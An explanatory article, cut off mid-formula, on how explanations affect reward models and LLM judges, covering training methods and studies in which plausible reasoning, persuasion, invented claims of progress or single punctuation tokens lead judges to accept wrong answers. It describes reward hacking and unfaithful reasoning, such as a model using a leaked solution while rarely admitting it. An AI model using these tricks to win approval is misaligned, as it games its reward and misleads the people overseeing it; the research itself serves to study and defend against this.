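# Explanations as reward signals: the role of explanation quality in reward modelling

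## Reward models, and what makes an explanation good

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores the output of another model. Researchers mainly use reward models to train large language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model gives the response a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

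Developers turned to reward models because many tasks have no formula for quality. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. No rule makes either poem correct, but a person can say which is better, and a reward model can learn from many such choices.

Language models usually write out their working on a maths problem before they state the result, and this working is called a chain of thought. An explanation is any text that the policy offers in support of its answer, including a chain of thought if the judge can see it. A judge is any model or person that decides how good an output is, and a reward model is a judge that developers use in training. If the reward model scores the explanation along with the answer, the policy learns to write explanations that score well. Whether this improves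 the policy depends on what the reward model treats as a good explanation. That can mean one that sounds right, one whose steps are true, one that reports how the policy arrived at the answer, or one that a reader can use to check the answer.

### Learning a score from preferences

The training data for a standard reward model consists of comparisons. A rater, human or machine, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then links the two scores to the probability of that choice:

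P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with another response's score.

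Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one and about 3 when it scores three points lower, so large mistakes dominate the updates. According to Lambert, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state after the last token into a single number. They commonly train for only one pass over the data, because further passes tend to overfit.

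A comparison records which response a rater preferred, but not why. A rater who chose a response for its sound argument and one who chose it for its confident tone would give it the same label. To capture how much better the winner was, Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss for pairs with a strong preference, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale. Even with a margin, the raters' reasons are missing, so the reward model fits whatever features of the text predict their choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists authoritative tone and formatting among the features that are easy to learn.

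### What developers do with the score

The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses and lowers that of the others. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the policy and a copy of it frozen before reinforcement learning began. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

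Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for reasoning tasks, samples several responses to one prompt and gives each an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. In the basic version with one reward per response, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad step on the way to a right answer as much as the answer itself.

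Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the score with β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π is the policy's probability for the response and π_ref is the frozen copy's. The loss falls as this ratio grows for the chosen response compared with the rejected one. A reward model can still influence DPO by supplying the pairs. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, sampled ten responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used the top and bottom ones as the chosen and rejected examples.

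In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Ferreira and colleagues used it, with N up to 16, to isolate the effect of the reward model. The policy is not trained, so any change in the selected explanations must come from the selection. A flawed score can still do damage without training, because more samples give the system more chances to find a response that scores well for the wrong reason.

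### Kinds of judge

A scalar reward model, the kind that preference training produces, outputs a single number without giving reasons. An outcome reward model estimates, usually at every token, whether the response will end in a correct answer. Its training labels depend only on the final answer, so flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer counts as a success. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning.

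A generative reward model writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. These reasons are the judge's rationale, as distinct from the policy's explanation. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) use the term more widely to include models that output only a word such as "yes", whose probability serves as the score. They credit generative models with better performance on unfamiliar data and with verdicts that people can inspect. Lambert reports that generative models tend to trail other reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The two assessments are compatible, since a model can score worse on a fixed test and still perform better when the data change. Neither establishes whether the written rationale led to the verdict.

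A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions for judging, and needs no special training. In MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, the judge's instructions were to compare two responses, write a short justification, and then declare a winner or a tie, while ignoring the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names. When developers use such verdicts as rewards, the judge serves as a generative reward model.

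A rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt, can make the judge's instructions more specific. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that requires 7 to 20 items, with weights of up to 5 for essential points and negative weights for common mistakes. If reasoning should come before the answer, the template requires an item for that. A rubric can therefore reward an explanation directly, but a criterion such as "shows each stage of the calculation" still leaves the judge to decide whether the stages are correct.

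An answer checker is a program that compares the final answer with a reference, or runs code against tests. It supplies an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer or verdict is right. In the simplest case, the reward is a fixed positive number for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Pan and colleagues say such rewards take few resources to compute, are easy to audit and are harder to exploit than learned ones. They also report that the reward for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined a correctness check with a format check. The format check required, among other things, that reasoning appear between designated markers, but it did not assess the quality of that reasoning.

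### Where explanations enter the score

Explanation quality affects reward most directly through the policy's own text. A scalar reward model gives one score to the whole response, given the prompt, so nobody can tell from the score how much the explanation and the answer each contributed. A better explanation can make up for a worse answer. Developers can avoid this by showing the judge only the answer, or by using an answer checker. The explanation then isn't rewarded directly, but training still changes it because the policy generated it on the way to the rewarded answer.

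A generative reward model may write a rationale before reaching a verdict, and the verdict then serves as the policy's reward. Developers can also train the rationale itself. They can reward the model for correct verdicts alone, in which case its rationales may still be wrong, or they can have a second model assess the rationales.

The policy and the judge can also be the same model. Pan and colleagues describe a scheme by Yuan and colleagues (2024) in which a model writes several responses, scores them itself, and learns from the resulting preference pairs through DPO. Repeated rounds improved both its responses and its judging. Wu and colleagues objected that the scheme focused too little on judging, and added a "meta-judge" that evaluates the model's evaluations. Other self-reward methods replace written assessments with the model's confidence or a majority vote among its answers. All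 of these methods can reward an error that the model makes both when answering and when judging, and the next round then builds on that error.

### Four meanings of "a good explanation"

Four properties of explanations need separate names. An explanation is plausible if it reads as coherent support for its answer, whether or not it is true. It is valid if its steps are true and establish the answer. It is faithful if it reports what caused the model to give the answer. It is checkable for a given reader if that reader can use it to tell whether the answer is right. Five responses to the prompt "simplify 16/64" show how these properties differ.

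Response A divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. If the model did work this way, the explanation is plausible, valid and faithful, and anyone who can divide can check it.

Response B also gets 1/4, but by cancelling the sixes in 16/64. This step is invalid even though the answer is right. Cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct value is 1/2. Among fractions below 1 with two digits above and below, the trick works in just four cases (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), excluding trivial ones that cancel final zeros, such as 10/20. B is still faithful if the model did cancel the digits. Educated people can also miss the mistake. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the author Haim Shapira, who once cancelled the sixes in front of a class of engineering students.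 Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half. This is an anecdote about one class, and the students may have been bored or polite, but a correct result does little to draw attention to the step before it.

Response C writes 16 as 2 to the fourth power and 64 as 2 to the sixth. It then states that only the exponents matter because the base is the same, and simplifies 4/6 to 2/3. Each sentence follows smoothly from the one before, but the answer is wrong. Dividing powers requires subtracting the exponents, which gives 2 to the power of −2, or 1/4. C is therefore plausible but invalid, and it may or may not be faithful, since the model may have used the mistaken method or produced it only after reaching the answer.

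Response D is identical to A, but the model copied 1/4 from a leaked answer key and added the division to make the answer look calculated. The explanation is as valid as A's, because its steps are true and establish the answer. But it is unfaithful, because the model didn't use those steps to get the answer.

Ferreira and colleagues created such a situation by giving Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, algebra problems and a "math book" of worked examples that included the solution to each problem, and telling it not to use the solutions. When the model always picked its most probable next token, its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when that solution was replaced with one to an unrelated problem, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points. The comparison doesn't show which individual responses relied on the solution, but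 across the test set the model used it far more often than it admitted.

Response E is a correct proof that its reader cannot follow. It might say that 16 and 64 have 2-adic valuations of 4 and 6, that every other prime has valuation zero in both, and that the quotient is therefore 1/4. (The 2-adic valuation of a whole number is the number of times 2 divides it.) A number theorist would accept this proof, but a pupil who has just learned fractions could not tell it from impressive-sounding nonsense. The explanation is therefore valid but not checkable by that pupil.

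The table lists the five cases. For the last column, the reader is the same pupil, who can multiply and divide but does not know the rules for exponents.

| Response | Answer | Plausible | Valid | Faithful | Checkable by the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Yes |
| B: cancels the sixes | 1/4 | To a careless reader | No | Yes, if the model did so | No |
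| C: compares the exponents | 2/3 | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| D: A's words, answer copied from a key | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| E: uses valuations | 1/4 | To a trained reader | Yes | Unknown | No |

Two entries depend heavily on who is reading. C is checkable for someone who knows how to divide powers, because they can find the error and see that 2/3 is wrong. An explanation can therefore be useful because it exposes a mistake. B helps less, because a careful reader sees that cancelling digits proves nothing but must still work out the fraction independently to learn that 1/4 is correct.

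Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish between faithfulness, correctness and persuasiveness. They define faithfulness as the match between the written steps and the computation that produced the answer, and note that a faithful chain of thought can be an accurate record of flawed reasoning. B is such a record, so training for faithfulness alone would not discourage it. Nor would training for validity alone discourage D.

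### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining a higher score without doing better at what the score's designers wanted it to measure. Wang and colleagues express the problem with two functions. The true objective, r\*(x, y), is how good response y to prompt x is by the designers' standards. Nobody can observe it directly, so training uses a substitute, r̃(x, y). The difference between them, r\* − r̃, is the "proxy gap", and optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that r̃ scores too highly. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for cases in which true quality falls as the score rises. The definition above is broader and also covers a policy that learns to pad its explanations for extra points while its answers stay the same.

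In the fraction example, suppose that the designers want valid arithmetic, so that r\* is 1 for a right answer with a valid explanation and 0 otherwise. An answer checker gives A, B, D and E a score of 1 and gives C a score of 0. This matches r\* on every response except B, for which the gap is −1. Even one error in five can matter. If the training problems happened to be 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, a policy that always cancelled digits would earn a perfect score but fail on 12/24. If the designers also cared about faithfulness, the checker's score for D would be too high as well.

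Replacing the checker with a judge of explanations leaves a different gap. A judge that rewarded fluent prose could rank C above B, and best-of-N would then return a wrong answer instead of a right one. This worry is realistic, since Pan and colleagues report that judges may score longer chains of reasoning higher regardless of their logic.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in each case to compression. The judge reduces a response's many relevant qualities to one number, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can receive the same score. Human preference data reduce many people's values to a single scale. An AI judge gives rewards that reflect its own blind spots, and an answer checker ignores the working. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce than the valid proof, training may favour it.

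Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains also appeared in the other reward model's scores. After that, the gains increasingly failed to carry over, because the policy had begun to exploit peculiarities of the model scoring it. The test probably understates the problem, since any bias common to both halves of the data, such as a preference for confident prose, would raise both scores. Similarly, Pan and colleagues note that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking but cannot eliminate it when the models make similar errors. The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it does not make the score more accurate.

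### What a judge needs to know

Plausibility is the only one of the four properties that a judge can fully assess from the text alone. The judge can report whether an explanation reads as coherent support without checking whether any of it is true.

A judge can check validity partly without outside help. One that can do the arithmetic can find the bad steps in B and C on its own. Longer calculations may require a calculator or a proof checker, and claims about the world must be compared with a source. A reference answer helps but isn't enough by itself, because B matches it despite containing a bad step.

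Judging whether readers can check an explanation requires evidence about those readers. The direct test is to give pupils explanations like E, some for right answers and some for wrong ones, and count how often they can tell which answers are right. Without this test, a judge may only be guessing that a pupil would struggle with E. The result for one group of readers may not hold for another group, or for a language model used in their place.

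Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires evidence about the model that wrote it. A and D consist of the same words, so a judge that sees only the prompt and the response cannot tell them apart. Even an answer key in the prompt shows only that the model could have copied the answer. Finding out whether it did requires examining the model's internal computation or changing its input, for instance by removing the key and running the model again.

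## Plausibility: how a fluent explanation changes a judge's verdict

A judge may treat a plausible explanation as a sign that the answer is right, as it might with response C's smooth argument for 2/3 in the fraction example. Researchers test how often this happens by showing a judge the same answer with different text around it, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the text.

### The JUPE benchmark

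*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this effect, called JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation). It has 250 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. A judge has to look at the image to know whether an answer is right, so an explanation for a wrong answer conflicts with evidence the judge can see.

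GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, gave 96 wrong and 84 right answers to the 180 questions in the main set. The other 70 questions are easy, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote wrong answers to them on purpose. Fourteen models judged the answers, from open models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. It chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and either "incorrect" verdict counted as a rejection.

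The judges saw each main-set answer on its own and with five kinds of explanation:

- A chain of thought is the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote together with the answer.
- A plain explanation is a justification that the model wrote afterwards for a given answer.
- A persuasive explanation is a rewritten chain of thought that uses one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or an appeal to experts.
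- An empty explanation is stock text about careful examination that mentions nothing specific to the question.
- A mismatched explanation is a chain of thought for a different question from the same domain.

Four people rated how well a sample of these texts read as reasoning for the answer, regardless of whether the answer was right. Chains of thought and persuasive explanations averaged about 4.5 out of 5, while empty and mismatched explanations averaged about 1.9.

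### More wrong answers get through

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average and accepted the other 57.6%. A plain explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, a chain of thought by 13.8 and a persuasive explanation by 12.5. With any of the three, the judges accepted about 70% of the wrong answers. Cai and colleagues call this effect "plausibility capture".

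The effect extended beyond borderline cases. A judge accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation. It accepted only 10% when the explanation was empty, which roughly indicates how many verdicts would have changed for other reasons, such as the random order of the four options.

Judges varied widely around these averages. The eight open models lost about 20 points, and one of them, InternVL3.5-8B, went from rejecting 41.7% of wrong answers to rejecting 10.4% with a plain explanation. Four of the six proprietary models lost between 4 and 13 points. The other two rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. The set has 96 wrong answers, so Gemini's smallest gain amounts to two answers. Luna's gain is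 larger, but it didn't carry over to a separate set of questions about objects in photographs. There, Luna's rejection rate fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with a plain explanation, while the average over 12 judges fell from 73.0% to 57.5%.

Knowing the answer seems to weaken an explanation's effect on a judge without removing it, so not knowing the answer is at most part of the reason judges give in. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the 14 models when it answered the main-set questions itself, but its rejection of wrong answers still fell from 40.6% to 30.2% with a chain of thought. On the 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93% of the time, yet persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

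JUPE normally shows the answer and the explanation in separate fields, whereas a policy usually writes them as one text. When Cai and colleagues merged the two for six open judges, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in separate fields. The main results may therefore understate the effect on ordinary responses. However, the proprietary judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available and might do better at a higher one. When asked to reason before their verdict, the six open judges still rated wrong answers 0.08 to 0.14 higher with explanations than without.

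### Discrimination and the threshold for acceptance

Explanations also made judges less likely to reject correct answers. They rejected 23.3% of correct answers without an explanation and 11.7% with a chain of thought. The judges may have learned something from the explanations, or they may have become more lenient. Signal detection theory, a framework for analysing yes-or-no judgements, distinguishes between these two possibilities.

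Signal detection theory assumes that the judge assigns each answer an internal strength of evidence and accepts the answer if this strength exceeds a threshold. The strengths of wrong answers form one bell curve, and those of correct answers form another with a higher mean. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the judge cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means. When c is negative, the judge leans towards accepting answers.

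Both quantities follow from two rejection rates:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Without an explanation, z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, which gives a d′ of about 0.54 and a c of about −0.46. With a chain of thought, z(0.286) = −0.565 and z(0.117) = −1.190, which gives a d′ of about 0.63 and a c of about −0.88. The judges' ability to tell right from wrong (d′) hardly changed, but their threshold (c) dropped considerably.

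The table repeats the calculation for all six conditions. The accuracy column assumes a pool in which half the answers are right.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 60% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | 59% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 58% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 59% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
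| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | 60% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 60% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

These values of d′ and c come from rates pooled over the 14 judges. Cai and colleagues calculated them for each judge and then averaged, which gives slightly different results. In their analysis, a chain of thought changes c by −0.45 (95% CI −0.56 to −0.36) and d′ by +0.09 (95% CI −0.10 to +0.31). The threshold therefore clearly drops, but the judges' ability to tell answers apart may have improved or worsened slightly.

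Accuracy can hide these effects, because gains on right answers offset losses on wrong ones, to an extent that depends on the share of answers that are right. At the rejection rates in the table, adding a chain of thought lowers the judge's accuracy from 49% to 41% if 80% of a policy's answers are wrong, as may happen when it trains on hard problems. If 80% of the answers are right, it raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 76%. A developer who tested the judge on easy problems would conclude that explanations help it.

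A lower threshold can affect training even when the method compares responses with each other. Such a method would ignore an increase in score shared by all responses, but explanations differ, so a wrong answer with a fluent explanation can score higher than a right answer with a clumsy one. When the reward is a simple accept or reject, even a shared drop in the threshold can reduce how much more reward right answers earn than wrong ones. In JUPE, judges accepted right answers 19.1 points more often than wrong ones without an explanation, but only 16.9 points more often with a chain of thought, even though d′ rose.

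### Claims and tone

The persuasive explanations in JUPE lowered the rejection of wrong answers no more than the plain ones did, although they contained more rhetoric. Three models rated each explanation's rhetoric on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages for the 41 techniques ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0, compared with 1.5 for plain explanations. These ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejection. In one of the two versions tested, threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and dense factual writing, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. A sensible-sounding reason for the answer seems to be enough to lower rejection, and a policy can produce one without any intent to persuade.

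*Gaming the Judge* (2026) separates tone from content in a different setting, using web agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as booking a hotel by clicking and typing on websites. A judge reads the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and screenshots of the pages, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The experiment took 800 recorded attempts and had another model rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Some rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more competent or more careful. Others changed the content by claiming progress that hadn't happened, blaming the website for problems it didn't have, or quietly redefining the task.

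Invented progress did the most harm, raising the false acceptance rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. (The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase.) In one case the agent had clicked on the wrong check-in date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called the attempt a failure. When the reasoning was rewritten to say that the date was right, the same judge called the attempt a success, even though the recorded click showed the wrong date. A more confident style raised false acceptance by 5 to 10 points, and a more careful style had less effect. Judges with stronger visual reasoning, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were less affected, though blaming the website still more than doubled o4-mini's rate, raising it by 7.5 points.

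These judges might err partly because they read screenshots poorly. To test this, the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions for GPT-4o. Invented progress then raised false acceptance by 17.5 points instead of 27.3. Poor vision may explain some of the difference, but most of the effect remained.

The confident style had a measurable effect in *Gaming the Judge*, but extra rhetoric had no effect on average in JUPE. The two experiments used different tasks, judges and rewriting models, so it's hard to say how much tone matters in general. In both, however, specific claims supporting the answer or the agent's success caused most of the damage.

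Persuasive remarks that have no bearing on the problem have smaller effects. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 judges solutions to maths problems that contained deliberate mistakes, to score from 0 to 5. They then added remarks based on seven techniques, including flattery, claims of expert approval, and claims that the judge had approved similar work before. Four judges scored solutions from six sets of problems, giving 24 averages for each technique. Stressing the effort behind the solution raised 23 of these averages, appealing to the judge's past verdicts raised 22, and asking for pity raised only seven.

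Most of the increases were small. The appeal to past verdicts raised scores by an average of 3.55%, or roughly 0.1 points on a typical score, counting only the cases in which the score rose. The largest increase from a single technique among the four judges was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average went from 3.88 to 4.19. Some remarks had the opposite effect; telling GPT-4o that most people agreed with the solution, for example, lowered its scores on all six sets, by 2.6% to 6.5%. Combining two techniques raised scores more, by up to 10.6% for Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model. Larger models were not consistently less susceptible to these techniques.

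The scores without any persuasion are arguably more worrying, because the four judges gave these faulty solutions averages between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Some of this may be partial credit for sound steps, but it leaves little room for correct solutions to score higher. Since every solution contained a mistake, the experiment cannot show whether persuasion made the judges worse at telling right from wrong or only more lenient.

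### Reward for text without an answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a reference answer often doesn't protect a judge from all of this, even though the judge only has to compare a policy's response with it. The paper tested generative reward models on responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a generic phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, with no reasoning or answer. The models passed many of these responses as correct. The researchers had come across the flaw in a training run, where the reward model kept rewarding such empty openings and so reinforced them.

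TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone in up to 35% of cases, and that some open models had false acceptance rates of up to 90% for generic openings. These figures are for the worst combinations of judge, text and test set. Typical rates were lower, but a policy needs only one opening that works to exploit a judge.

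In JUPE, by contrast, empty explanations made judges slightly stricter. Those explanations came with an actual answer, which the judges could compare with the image, whereas the responses in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues gave the judge nothing to compare. Reward models may fail here because they rarely see such responses in training and so have never learned to reject them.

The repair fits this account. Zhao and colleagues cut responses down to a generic opening, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to the reward model's training data. The resulting Master-RMs resisted the empty openings without losing their ability to check normal answers. The 32B version reached 95.2% and 86.8% accuracy on public answer-checking benchmarks, outperforming GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The repair is narrow, though, because a judge that has learned to reject an empty opening hasn't necessarily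 learned to find the mistake in a complete and fluent explanation.

### Effects on people

People supply much of the preference data for reward models, so it matters whether explanations sway them too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) chose a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. People rated how likely each answer was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). GPT-4o then wrote one argument for each answer and one against it, and the researchers collected 3,000 more ratings from people who saw one or both arguments.

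Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right ones. The gap between the two shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on questions about social situations, and from 1.94 to 1.05 on questions about general knowledge. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious, so an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible" makes them doubt it. The comparison is imperfect because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the overall shift in ratings on the social questions narrowly missed statistical significance.

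Seventeen language models rated the same answers. Supporting arguments raised their ratings of both right and wrong answers, but raised the ratings of wrong answers much more. OpenAI's models, for example, rated wrong answers about 0.9 to 1.0 points higher and right answers about 0.25 points higher. Part of this difference may be because right answers were already near the top of the scale and had less room to rise, but that cannot explain why people's ratings of right answers fell.

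Arguments against an answer affected people's ratings more than arguments for it, lowering their ratings of right answers by more than a point. When people saw both arguments, they still rated right answers 0.65 to 0.75 points lower than when they saw no argument. At least for common-sense questions, adding a counterargument to every explanation could make human ratings less useful as training data.

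### When an explanation is evidence

Hiding explanations from the judge would prevent all these effects, but it would also withhold real information. Explanations can point to the relevant part of an image, remind the judge of a fact, or expose the step where an answer went wrong.

When *Gaming the Judge* removed the agents' original, unmanipulated reasoning, judges recognised fewer of the true successes, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini. Many judges also scored lower on F1, which combines the share of successes a judge finds with the share of its "success" verdicts that are right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges with and without access to reasoning on factual and mathematical questions. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges could use some of the reasoning as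 evidence, but reasoning that looked high-quality still misled them. In controlled experiments, both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning influenced the verdicts.

Bayes' rule gives the condition under which an explanation should change a verdict:

odds that the answer is right, given the explanation = prior odds × P(explanation | right) / P(explanation | wrong)

Suppose a judge initially considers an answer equally likely to be right or wrong, and notices only whether its explanation is coherent. If a policy writes coherent explanations for 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, coherence doubles the odds that the answer is right, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. If the policy writes coherent explanations for 90% of both, coherence should not change the judge's estimate. Language models can easily write fluent explanations for any answer, so the second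 case is increasingly the one that applies. To learn more from an explanation, the judge has to check its claims.

The results from JUPE resemble the second case. When asked, GPT-5.4 mini wrote plain explanations for both right and wrong answers. These explanations raised the judges' d′ by only 0.04 on average, and the confidence interval included zero. The judges still became much more willing to accept answers, treating coherence as evidence of correctness even though it provided little.

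Some judges did discriminate better with explanations. The clearest case is Gemma 3-27B, an open model that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones without them (d′ was about 0.2). With a chain of thought, its rejection of right answers fell from 33.3% to 9.5%, while its rejection of wrong answers fell only from 40.6% to 32.3%, so its d′ rose by 0.66. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's d′ fell by 0.29. Across the 14 judges, d′ rose for seven or eight, depending on the type of explanation, and fell for the rest.

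A higher d′ doesn't prove that a judge has used the explanation's content. GPT-5.6 Luna's d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, but it also rose by 0.29 with empty ones, which said nothing about the question. The gain with empty text must come from something other than evidence, perhaps the longer prompt or chance, since Luna's verdicts involved some random sampling. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to content. Its threshold rose by about the same small amount with plain, persuasive, chain-of-thought and empty explanations. Cai and colleagues could therefore conclude that it didn't show plausibility capture in their main test, but not that it checked the explanations.

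Extra text alone was not enough to win acceptance from most judges, since empty explanations slightly raised the threshold. Mismatched explanations raised it sharply for all 14 judges, even though these explanations were as fluent as the other chains of thought. The judges evidently noticed whether an explanation supported the answer. Although they were instructed to judge the answer, mismatched explanations led them to reject 54% of right answers, more than twice as many as with no explanation. A plausible explanation for a wrong answer passes the same check, because it supports the answer and its error is in what it claims about the image.

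The judges still looked at the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. Both the text and the image affected the verdict, but the text often outweighed the image. In the separate test with photographs, plain explanations had reduced the share of wrong answers that judges rejected to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object that the answer named reduced it further, to 50.3%, although the box showed only where the object was, not that it was the right one.

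### Instructions that make judges stricter

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions on ten judges that read persuasive explanations. Without any addition, these judges rejected 24.4% of wrong answers, compared with 40.2% when they saw no explanation. The rate rose to 30.4% when the judges were told to be conservative about accepting answers, and to 27.5% when they were told to work out the answer independently first. Two warnings about the explanation's influence and a request to summarize the explanation had almost no effect.

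Cai and colleagues describe the two best results as improvements of 25% and 13%, but those percentages are relative to the low rate with explanations. The absolute gains are 6.0 and 3.1 points, which recover 38% and 20% of the drop the explanations had caused. The conservative instruction also raised the share of right answers that judges rejected, from 11.3% to 14.3%. Applying the formulas above to these averages shows that c moved from about −0.95 to −0.79, while d′ rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, so the instruction mostly made the judges stricter and did little to help them find errors.

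An instruction that helps one judge can harm another. Asking for a summary raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate for wrong answers from 15.7% to 31.1%, but lowered Gemma 3-12B's from 25.8% to 15.8%. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rate to 48.5%, higher than without any explanation, but also made it reject two and a half times as many right answers. Developers would have to test each instruction on the judge they intend to use and count right and wrong answers separately.

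*Gaming the Judge* reports the same trade-off for web agents. Invented progress in the agent's reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 27 points, but by 18 when the judge was warned not to trust that reasoning. The warning cut the rise from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B, a small open model. Checking the attempt against a list of required steps helped less consistently. Taking a majority vote over more verdicts, or letting the judge think for longer, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Across the judges, strong warnings and removing the reasoning also cut recognition of true successes by 10 to 20 points.

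Hwang and colleagues tried two prompts on Qwen 2.5 14B as a judge. Telling it to ignore persuasion reduced score inflation from some techniques, including appeals to its past verdicts, but not from others, such as stressing the effort behind the solution. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the inflation worse, because the judge included the persuasive remarks in its rationale and used them to justify a higher score. A written rationale protects against persuasion only if its reasons are sound, and developers may need to train judges to reason soundly.

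## Persuasion under training: what models learn from a judge that can be swayed

The judges in the experiments above scored fixed responses. In training, the policy adapts to its judge, so a bias that changes a few verdicts in a test can also change what the policy writes.

### How a bias becomes an incentive

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects one. The policy's expected reward is

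R = p·a + (1 − p)·b

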